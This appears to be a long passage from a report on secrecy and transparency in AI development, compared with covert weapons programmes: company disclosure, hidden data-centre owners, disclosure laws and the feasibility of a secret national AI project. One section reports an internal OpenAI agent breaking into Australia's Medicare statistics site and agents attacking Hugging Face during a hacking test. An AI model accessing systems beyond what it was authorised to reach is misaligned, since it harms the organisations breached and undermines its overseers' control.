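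The number of people employed was a poor predictor of how long the known programmes stayed secret. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and stayed secret for about 15 years, longer than Libya's much smaller effort. It mattered more whether someone who understood the whole programme could reach a foreign government. Pasechnik was one of at least 50,000 people, but as an institute director he could explain the programme's purpose and name its sites, and British officials could question him for months. A technician who believed the cover story could have defected without revealing much.

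Purchase records are useful to investigators because some are held outside the country running the programme. Libya depended on a foreign network for its enrichment equipment, so Western agencies could learn about its programme by watching the sellers. Investigators can also compare an order with what a civilian user would plausibly need, as they did with Iraq's hospitals. A state that makes everything itself avoids this risk but needs more factories and skilled staff at home.

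Satellite images are most useful when a site's appearance reveals its purpose. South Africa's test site in the Kalahari Desert was hard to explain as anything else, whereas Biopreparat's institutes looked like places that made medicines, and some of them did make medicines. Syria built walls and a roof around its reactor to hide the distinctive shape. The building was visible in satellite images for years, but photographs from inside were needed to establish what it was.

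## 2015–2026: why AI companies are visible, and what they keep private

AI companies need investors, customers, staff, land and electricity, and they have to reveal something to get each of them. Iraq and the Soviet Union, by contrast, funded their hidden weapons programmes from state budgets and had nothing to sell. AI companies can still choose what to hold back, and since 2020 several of the largest have kept publishing how well their models perform but much less about how they build them.

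### What companies have to reveal

Investors want to see a company's accounts before they invest. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish theirs, which is how Fitzgerald could add up $720–740 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were still private in the summer of 2026 and did not have to publish quarterly accounts. But Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and both figures are full-year projections from recent sales, so they are less reliable than audited accounts.

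Selling a model reveals much of what it can do, because anyone who pays for it can test it. Companies also compete on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks, and publish their scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor scored around the bottom 10%. Outsiders can't always check what such scores mean. A model trained on the questions can do well without being more capable, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

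Outsiders can also track whom AI companies hire and lose. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British research firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki found that language-model specialists made up a larger share of the people leaving Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, than of the people joining it. The Soviet Union made this kind of analysis much harder for the CIA by keeping the names of its leading rocket engineers secret.

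### Data centres with hidden owners

A company that wants to build a data centre has to deal with landowners and local officials, but it does not always have to give its name. In March 2025 three men offered Timothy Grosser, a doctor and farmer in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250 acres. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News investigation, reports that one of them claimed to represent a "Fortune 100 company" but would not name the company, say what it wanted to build, or give his own name. Grosser could have learned a little more by signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to pass on what he is told. The agreement did not name the company either, and he refused to sign it.

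NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states. In a majority of cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and worked with what appeared to be shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide the real developer. Five elected officials from different counties said the agreements prevented them from telling voters what they knew. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities he studied. He thinks the true number is probably higher, because officials may not treat every agreement as a public record.

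In Mason County, residents and NBC News asked for the project's documents but failed to get them, because Kentucky law exempts records about where a business might locate until someone has publicly disclosed the business's interest. But records from the East Kentucky Power Cooperative showed that a new customer wanted 2.2 gigawatts for a data centre by 2031. That would power about 20,000 of the 100-kilowatt Nvidia racks described earlier, before allowing for cooling. Anyone who found these records could estimate the project's size without knowing who was behind it.

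Permit applications do not always name the real developer. A firm called Willowbend Capital filed some on Google's behalf without mentioning Google, according to Quartz (2026).

Reporters have nevertheless identified several hidden owners from ordinary paperwork. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, were under an NDA about "Project Blue", a $3.6 billion data centre planned just outside Tucson. A leak to Arizona Luminaria, a local news site, revealed the project. Through a public records request, NBC News obtained a county memo naming Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, as the company behind it. Matt Heinz, a member of the county's governing board, said he did not realise the agreement covered him until a spokesperson for the developer called to accuse him of breaking it. Tucson's leaders, whose city would have supplied the water and power, knew little until late in the process.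 After a public outcry, the city council rejected the project.

The developer of a 600-acre site in Piqua, Ohio, used the name J5 LLC. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 to Meta through a filing by J5's Nevada branch. The filing gave a building at Meta's headquarters as the branch's address and listed David Kling, a former senior lawyer at Facebook (now Meta), as J5's manager. Together, these details make the identification fairly convincing. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook. Hunterbrook has an investment affiliate, which it said held no positions related to the article.

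Hunterbrook also points to a woman who signed J5's papers and those of several confirmed Meta companies. This is weaker evidence, because she works for a firm that registers businesses for clients. Of the 78 companies that list her as an officer, Hunterbrook could link only six to data centres.

Companies say they need secrecy to keep their plans from competitors, and NDAs are common in other kinds of industrial development. Some local officials say that if they refused to sign NDAs, they would lose projects or know even less about them. Tyler McHugh, who runs Mason County's industrial development authority, gave NBC a different reason, saying that if he told everyone what he knew, it would become "a huge mess" that companies don't want to deal with.

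Like Vannevar Bush's wish to keep the bomb away from a congressional committee, this kind of secrecy takes away other people's chance to object. An environmental group in Minnesota says officials in Farmington had been planning one project for six months before residents knew it was a data centre. A developer cannot hide a data centre for long, but a few months may be enough if officials make the important decisions in that time.

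The secrecy has also strengthened the opposition. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the undisclosed backers of one project withdrew after thousands of residents campaigned against it, and the city then banned new data centres for a year. Legislators in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio have introduced bills against data-centre NDAs, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned these NDAs at the agencies he oversees. Spotlight PA (2026) had used records requests to find at least eight in the state, some signed by officials in Shapiro's administration.

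Banning NDAs may not change much by itself. Wisconsin Watch found that local leaders had signed them for at least four large projects in Wisconsin. But WPR, reporting on the same investigation, notes that there was also secrecy in the three other communities with pending projects, where nobody had signed an NDA.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it encouraged its researchers to publish their work, and in May 2020 it still described its main model in detail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, lists the main design choices and training settings for eight versions of the model. The largest had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

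The paper also gives the mixture of training data: about 60% web pages from a public archive, 22% pages found through links, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. It names the type of chip, identifies Microsoft as the provider of the computers, and reports that a programming error left some test material in the training data. But it labels the two collections of books only "Books1" and "Books2", without listing what was in them.

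These figures let a reader estimate how much computing the training took. A common rule is that training needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

A competitor could use this number to judge what it would cost to build something similar.

Less than three years later, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving no details of the model's size, hardware, computing, data or training method. One chart shows that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Its horizontal axis gives computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much computing GPT-4 took.

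OpenAI gave its safety and commercial reasons together, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. The safety reason resembles Leo Szilard's 1939 argument that published results would help dangerous people as well as friendly ones. But OpenAI had a product to protect, and the commercial reason alone would probably have been enough. The company also said it planned to give further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

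In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers and a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI work. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

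Researchers build their reputations on papers, so an embargo can make a laboratory less attractive to work for. Physicists had a similar concern about credit in 1940, and Gregory Breit had to reassure them. Zeki thinks DeepMind's new rules may have hurt its recruitment. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%.

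The evidence that the embargo caused this is weak. The comparison starts before the FT reported the new rules, and current and former staff told Nolan about other causes, including rivals' pay offers and DeepMind's shift from open-ended research to products. OpenAI had also stopped publishing the details of its main models, but it could evidently still recruit, hiring 5.7 researchers and engineers in 2025 for every one who left.

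### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and has appeared three times since 2023. The December 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026.

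The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, awarding a point for each one its disclosures satisfy. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, seven of which prepared their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices or disclose more.

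| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year.

The drop in the average overstates how much individual companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised its indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

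Some of the decline is real, because companies have stopped disclosing facts they used to disclose. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published how much computing and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not, although it was still one of the three highest scorers. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

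Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM mainly sells to other businesses, which may want to know what they are buying, and it may have less to lose from disclosure than a company competing to build the most capable model. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low rank but gain little from a high one.

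*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids the problem of changing indicators by applying the same 24 to every model. It covers only how companies documented pretraining, the main stage of training, for 41 models or groups of models. Outsiders can download all of these models, so the study doesn't cover those that companies keep on their own servers, such as GPT-4. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, disclosure fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times.

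The score for Meta's Llama models fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the share from each, but the later reports did not. Islam and Zaman used a version of ChatGPT for the first round of scoring, then checked every score themselves.

### What companies have but have not released

A company can use an AI system for its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This practice, called internal deployment, means the company has systems that outsiders cannot test. Companies had such untested systems before 2026. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for launch since early August 2022, about seven months before its release, according to the safety document attached to the GPT-4 report. Three cases from 2026 show how outsiders now learn about unreleased systems.

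In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The dates are in Australian time:

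- 19 June: The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, turns to Medicare's statistics site, and retrieves both public and non-public files. It is an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public ones.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.
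- 11 September: The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- About 19 September: The Prime Minister's office hears of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public later that month at the United Nations General Assembly. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The headline's figure counts from the breach on 18 June, US time, to 10 September, Australian time. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

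OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, which is a different problem from secrecy. It then waited at least 29 days before writing to Services Australia. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

On 16 September OpenAI published a policy on reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which appeared to mention Medicare. Under the policy, cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track". A public announcement could tell hackers about a weakness that the organisation has not yet fixed. That is a good reason to delay the announcement, but also a reason to warn the organisation itself at once.

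From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and it published a technical report on 26 August. The public heard about this attack much sooner than the Medicare breach because Hugging Face noticed it and chose to disclose it.

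OpenAI chose to reveal another unreleased model. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had written. Many came with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians can verify those results without access to the model, but they cannot test for themselves how often it fails or what else it can do. GCHQ gave up credit for public-key cryptography for more than two decades, whereas a company that wants customers and recruits has a reason to advertise results before it is ready to sell the system that produced them.

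### Disclosure laws

Three laws require companies to disclose some information about their most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of AI companies' safety policies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The table lists the laws' main requirements that can apply before a model is released.

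| Law | What the company must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its policy for managing catastrophic risks, including those from its own internal use of models | The public |
| SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
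| RAISE Act | Its safety policy | The public |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act | That a general-purpose model has crossed the law's computing threshold, or is going to, within two weeks of knowing | The European Commission |

The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times the estimate for GPT-3. California's law has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its rules on internal use apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

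None of these provisions requires a company to tell the public that a particular unreleased model exists. Under SB 53, a company has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. California officials may learn more from the summaries about internal use, but the law exempts those summaries from public records requests. The European rules apply to models that a company puts on the market and generally exclude earlier research and development, so they probably would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

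The laws would not necessarily have sped up the Medicare disclosure either. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nothing known about the Medicare breach clearly fits this definition, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it to California. The law also does not require companies to notify foreign governments. Australia plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual reports on critical incidents that year, but only with anonymised and combined information.

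## 2017–2026: governments, secret AI programmes and the Manhattan Project comparison

In 2017 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, began telling American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do any mental task at least as well as a person. Altman said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things."

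### Claims about a secret Chinese project

This account comes from "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discuss their reporting in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Press summaries of the article differ on how thoroughly anyone checked Altman's claim. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, reports that one official looked into it and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that intelligence officials found no evidence of such a project and that Altman promised proof but never supplied it.

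One unnamed official's conclusion is not conclusive, because outsiders have typically needed six to eight years to discover a covert weapons programme. But no known evidence for Altman's claim emerged in the nine years between the claim and the *New Yorker* article. Chinese official documents of the time don't support it either. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the term that Beijing now uses for AGI could safely be read in 2017 as "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal.

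Altman had reason to make the claim whether or not it was true. But a claim that helps someone raise money can still be right. NASA's James Webb spoke of a Soviet competitor in 1963, and he turned out to be right. Officials could test such a claim only by asking for evidence, as they did with Altman.

More recent evidence on China is mixed, partly because writers mean different things by a Manhattan Project. The Wire China reports no signs of a major investment in such a project for AGI, and ChinaTalk describes China's pursuit of AGI as a bottom-up movement. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project within the Communist Party's increasingly centralised planning. It cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. These accounts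 are compatible, since a government can prioritise AGI without funding one giant programme. The institute is also a poor example of secrecy, since its name openly refers to AGI.

Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that a military complex under construction in south-west Beijing may conceal an AGI programme. The site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground building, according to *Financial Times* reporting he cites. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was giving his personal opinion. He argues that a military headquarters would explain the guards and the digging, and that a nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. He also thinks a large training run works best on one huge campus, because chips lose time when they exchange data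 over long distances.

Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and describes his search as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to hide any evidence. That is true, but it means finding nothing can never count against his theory. Everything he lists would also be there if the complex were only a command centre, so his argument shows at most that the site has room for a data centre.

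The best-documented secret Chinese project in this field is an effort to build chipmaking machines. In December 2025 Reuters, citing people who knew about the project, reported that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produces extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers use to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of such machines, and export controls keep them out of China. The same people said that former ASML engineers had worked on the prototype, some under false names, and that it had not yet made working chips.

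The Shenzhen prototype, like Biopreparat, became known because people talked. The prototype also matters to whether China could later hide a large AI effort. Libya's foreign suppliers exposed its enrichment programme, and a country that has to buy its AI chips abroad runs the same risk. A country that can make its own chips has no foreign seller for other governments to watch, but it also has to hide its chip factories.

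### What the American government has done in the open

The Manhattan Project comparison entered official American policy debate through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reports, was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would try to reach AGI before anyone else. The commission also wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to a passage quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024).

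The commission asked in a public report for money and urgency like the Manhattan Project's. Its plan to pay private companies through long contracts also differs from Vannevar Bush's 1942 proposal, because Congress would have to approve the contracting powers knowing their purpose. Congress does not have to follow the commission's advice, but Axios (2025) found a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, which suggests that Congress would at least have considered an open request for money.

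Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. On 24 November that year, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to build a shared AI platform for scientific research. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes the effort as comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The platform is meant to combine the department's supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The Department of Energy (2025) announced the mission the same day, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

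The order gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order does not mention AGI and gives no budget. Much of the work is "subject to available appropriations", so the department needs money from Congress, whose members can ask what it is for.

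Parts of the Genesis Mission can still be secret. The order requires the department to follow the rules on classified information and to vet outside researchers who want to use the platform. The Secretary must report on progress to the President every year, but the order does not require anyone to publish the reports. Outsiders know that the programme exists and what it is for, but they may learn much less about the models it produces.

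The same is true of the government's use of commercial AI for secret work. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that American national security agencies were already using versions of its Claude models in classified settings. In February 2026 the company fell out with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use Claude to launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance. WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* reports that the Pentagon then called Anthropic a national security risk, Trump barred federal agencies from using its tools, and Anthropic sued. Altman said publicly that he stood with Anthropic while privately negotiating for the same contract, according to Marantz, and OpenAI soon replaced it.

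The public therefore learned which companies were supplying the Pentagon and which uses they were arguing about, but not what the military was doing with the models. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project heard a supplier argue with the Army about how to use the bomb. Anthropic could take its dispute to court because it owned the product, had other customers and was not working on a programme whose existence it had to keep secret.

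Officials have also become involved before companies release their models. In July 2026 Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration in the weeks before the wide release of its GPT-5.6 models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce and Treasury Secretaries took part and that Altman did not say what the changes were. In Pozen's terms this is a shallow secret, since journalists and members of Congress know enough to ask about the changes.

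### The case for a closed national project

In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that around 2026 or 2027 people in Washington would start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI laboratories might help prompt the question.

Espionage is central to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), for which the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists. Leading AI companies believe they will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gladstone AI accepts that they could be right, and says that whoever controlled such a system would have an unmatched strategic advantage. It also says that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, China could copy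 what the United States had paid to develop, or sabotage the work before it was finished. Companies' security is good enough to keep them in business, but Gladstone AI doubts that it is enough against a hostile state.

Outsiders cannot easily assess its claim about *every* laboratory, since evidence of a spy still at work would be secret. The general risk is easier to accept, because the Soviet Union obtained thousands of pages about the bomb from a project with guards, censors and background checks, and AI companies began with much weaker protection.

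But the Manhattan Project's history suggests that a government takeover of AI development would be a limited remedy for espionage, since Klaus Fuchs spied from inside Los Alamos, the project's most isolated site. A closed AI project could keep papers, visitors and foreign-made equipment out of its buildings, which would help, but it would still depend on people who understood the work and could pass on what they remembered. Hiding the project's existence would add little protection against a state that already had an informant inside.

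### The case against the nuclear comparison

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the nuclear analogy now dominates discussion of AI and is misdirecting American policy. One of her main concerns is who makes the dangerous decisions. The American President alone can order a nuclear launch, while the heads of a few companies decide whether to release an AI model. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful where it draws attention to how much power individuals hold, and notes that members of Congress have proposed limiting the President's power to use nuclear weapons first.

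In her view, the comparison fails to capture how AI causes harm. A President who orders a nuclear launch kills people directly, while a company that releases a model may enable someone else to attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon later. AI companies routinely release models to the public, which no government has done with nuclear weapons. An AI policy built on guarding a few weapons in a few places would miss much of this danger.

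Ownership creates a more practical difficulty for a secret national project. The government owned the atomic bomb from the start and was its only customer, whereas today's leading AI models, and most of the computers that run them, belong to companies with millions of customers. A government that wanted exclusive control would have to buy the companies, force them to cooperate or build its own version. Under either of the first two options, customers would notice at once if existing products were withdrawn, and rivals could go on studying them if they stayed on sale. Building its own version would avoid both problems, but the government would start well behind the companies.

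The people with the necessary skills also work for those companies. The Manhattan Project recruited from universities when the war had already disrupted normal careers. A rule admitting only native-born Americans would have excluded scientists it relied on, such as Leo Szilard and Edward Teller. An AI project would have to compete with very high pay. Marantz says that Ilya Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google to help start OpenAI.

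Sutskever's choice is also evidence that researchers consider more than pay. Farrow says that OpenAI attracted leading researchers by presenting itself as a nonprofit that would put safety first. A government might make a similar appeal, particularly in a crisis, but it could not do so widely and keep the project's existence secret. Recruiting quietly would be slower, and might still be noticed by firms such as Zeki, which already track where thousands of AI researchers work.

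These objections are strongest against a copy of the Manhattan Project in which the government owns everything and outsiders know nothing. They are weaker against a plan to improve security at company laboratories, which the government could carry out openly.

### A forecast from eleven people

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance of a government-led project. They made initial estimates, discussed them and then made final ones. The organisers averaged the results without asking the group to agree.

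The question was whether such a project would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. In principle, researchers could test for this by having one team work unaided for ten weeks and another work with the AI for one week, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which team produced which. Participants had to assume that the first such system would be built in the United States by 2035.

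A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and obtained the finished model to use as it wished. A company's training run would not count if the White House received daily reports on it and could halt it, but never halted it or acquired the model. It would also not count if a law merely made the company hand over a copy of the model after training.

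The average of the participants' median estimates was 34%, made up of these possibilities:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalising a company partway through | 4% |
| Legally compelling a company | 3% |

The forecasters put the probability of a government-led project at 28% on average, and the policy experts put it at 40%. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. Few participants changed their minds after discussion. The forecasting website Metaculus gave 13% for a similar question about a "government project", but that question defined advanced AI differently.

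Participants also saw what share of 35 earlier American innovations came from government-led projects. The share was 78% for megaprojects, 57% for technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 23% for past advances in AI. Someone who compares advanced AI to the atomic bomb will therefore start from a much higher estimate than someone who compares it to a chatbot. Participants expected competition with China to push the government towards a project. They thought tight budgets, a preference for private business and a shortage of expertise inside the government would hold it back, and that AI might advance too quickly for officials to act.

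The workshop forecast who would control a project but gave no probability that it would be secret. The nearest figure is a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would run the project if there was one. Multiplying this by the probability of there being a project gives about a 16% chance of a project under their control. That project could still be public, as much military research is, and a civilian department could run a secret one, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear weapon design. The most likely form, a consortium of laboratories, would be one of the harder forms to hide because it would involve many companies and staff.

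### Could a secret budget pay for it?

Writing for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate the cost of a national AI project in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* The United States would spend about $122 billion a year if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of national output, 0.4%. Their Apollo comparison gives $244 billion, because they count NASA's entire peak budget, about 0.8% of output, whereas Stine counted only the Moon programme.

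Here is how they turn $244 billion a year into computing:

1. The project buys equipment for three years and spends 80% of its money on hardware.
2. An H100 chip performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar it costs, and newer chips improve on this by 30% a year. Three years of purchases therefore provide 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
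3. A training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, but simpler arithmetic doubles what they can do. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, several thousand times their estimate for GPT-4.

A second method, based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations on 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho treat a range of this size as feasible by the end of 2027. They did not predict that a project would happen or specify how secret it would be.

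Even the cheaper version, at $122 billion a year, would cost more than the $109 billion that the national and military intelligence programmes received in fiscal 2026, and the more expensive one would cost more than twice that budget. The Pentagon has other classified programmes, but hiding $122 billion a year among them would also displace a great deal of other work.

A smaller project could fit within the intelligence budget. If officials diverted a tenth of the total, about $11 billion a year, for three years, scaling down Berg and Ho's first calculation gives roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations. That is about 13 times their estimate for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in mid-2025. But they also cite about fourfold annual growth in the computing used to train the largest models. If that continued for three years from Grok 3, the companies' largest run would use around five times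 as much computing as the secret one. The secret project would probably have less computing power than the leading companies, but it could still build a very capable model, and better methods might make up some of the difference.

The published totals might not reveal the hypothetical project either. The Pentagon's military intelligence request for fiscal 2027 rose by roughly $16 billion without explanation. That is more than the project would need, though nothing suggests that the increase was for a secret AI model. The intelligence and appropriations committees could object if the agencies described the spending honestly.

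A full-sized project would have to hide its hardware and power use as well as its spending. Its 27 million H100-equivalents would be about 25 times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site by compute in late 2026. They would draw about 7.4 gigawatts, compared with an average of 5.7 for New York City. Berg and Ho reach the 27 million figure by assuming that one project gets most of the country's AI hardware, so its purchases would leave companies short of chips and show up in Nvidia's sales.

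The government could avoid many of these purchases by taking over computers that companies had already bought. Berg and Ho estimate that bringing the country's AI computing under one organisation would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing as it had before. In 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expected to spend about six times the $122 billion, mostly on AI, so much of the equipment would already be in known buildings. The government would then have to hide who was using the machines and what they were training, and it would need a cover story for the customers who suddenly could not rent them.

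## 2023–2026: could a very large AI effort be hidden?

A secret AI project would need either its own data centres or machines in somebody else's. Outsiders can look for a secret data centre using satellite images, electricity records, and manufacturers' sales figures for AI chips. Images and electricity records can point to a particular building, and sales figures can show only that some chips are unaccounted for, but none of these sources shows what the chips are computing.

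### Two data centres seen from above

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with official statements about two data centres. The first, at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, belongs to the company Khazna, which announced the 100-megawatt project on 15 October 2024 and said work had begun. An image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, so the statement was accurate. An image from May, five months before the announcement, already shows two fenced construction yards.

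Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but large parts of the foundations were still missing on 3 April, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. It later gave December 2026 for an initial phase, which fits the images much better.

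The second site was Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis. The local utility had published the planned capacity of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the Federation inferred a similar capacity. This matches the utility's statement that xAI would receive another 150 megawatts. Images also helped local people check whether xAI was keeping to its permits. The company had permission for 15 gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints xAI removed the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

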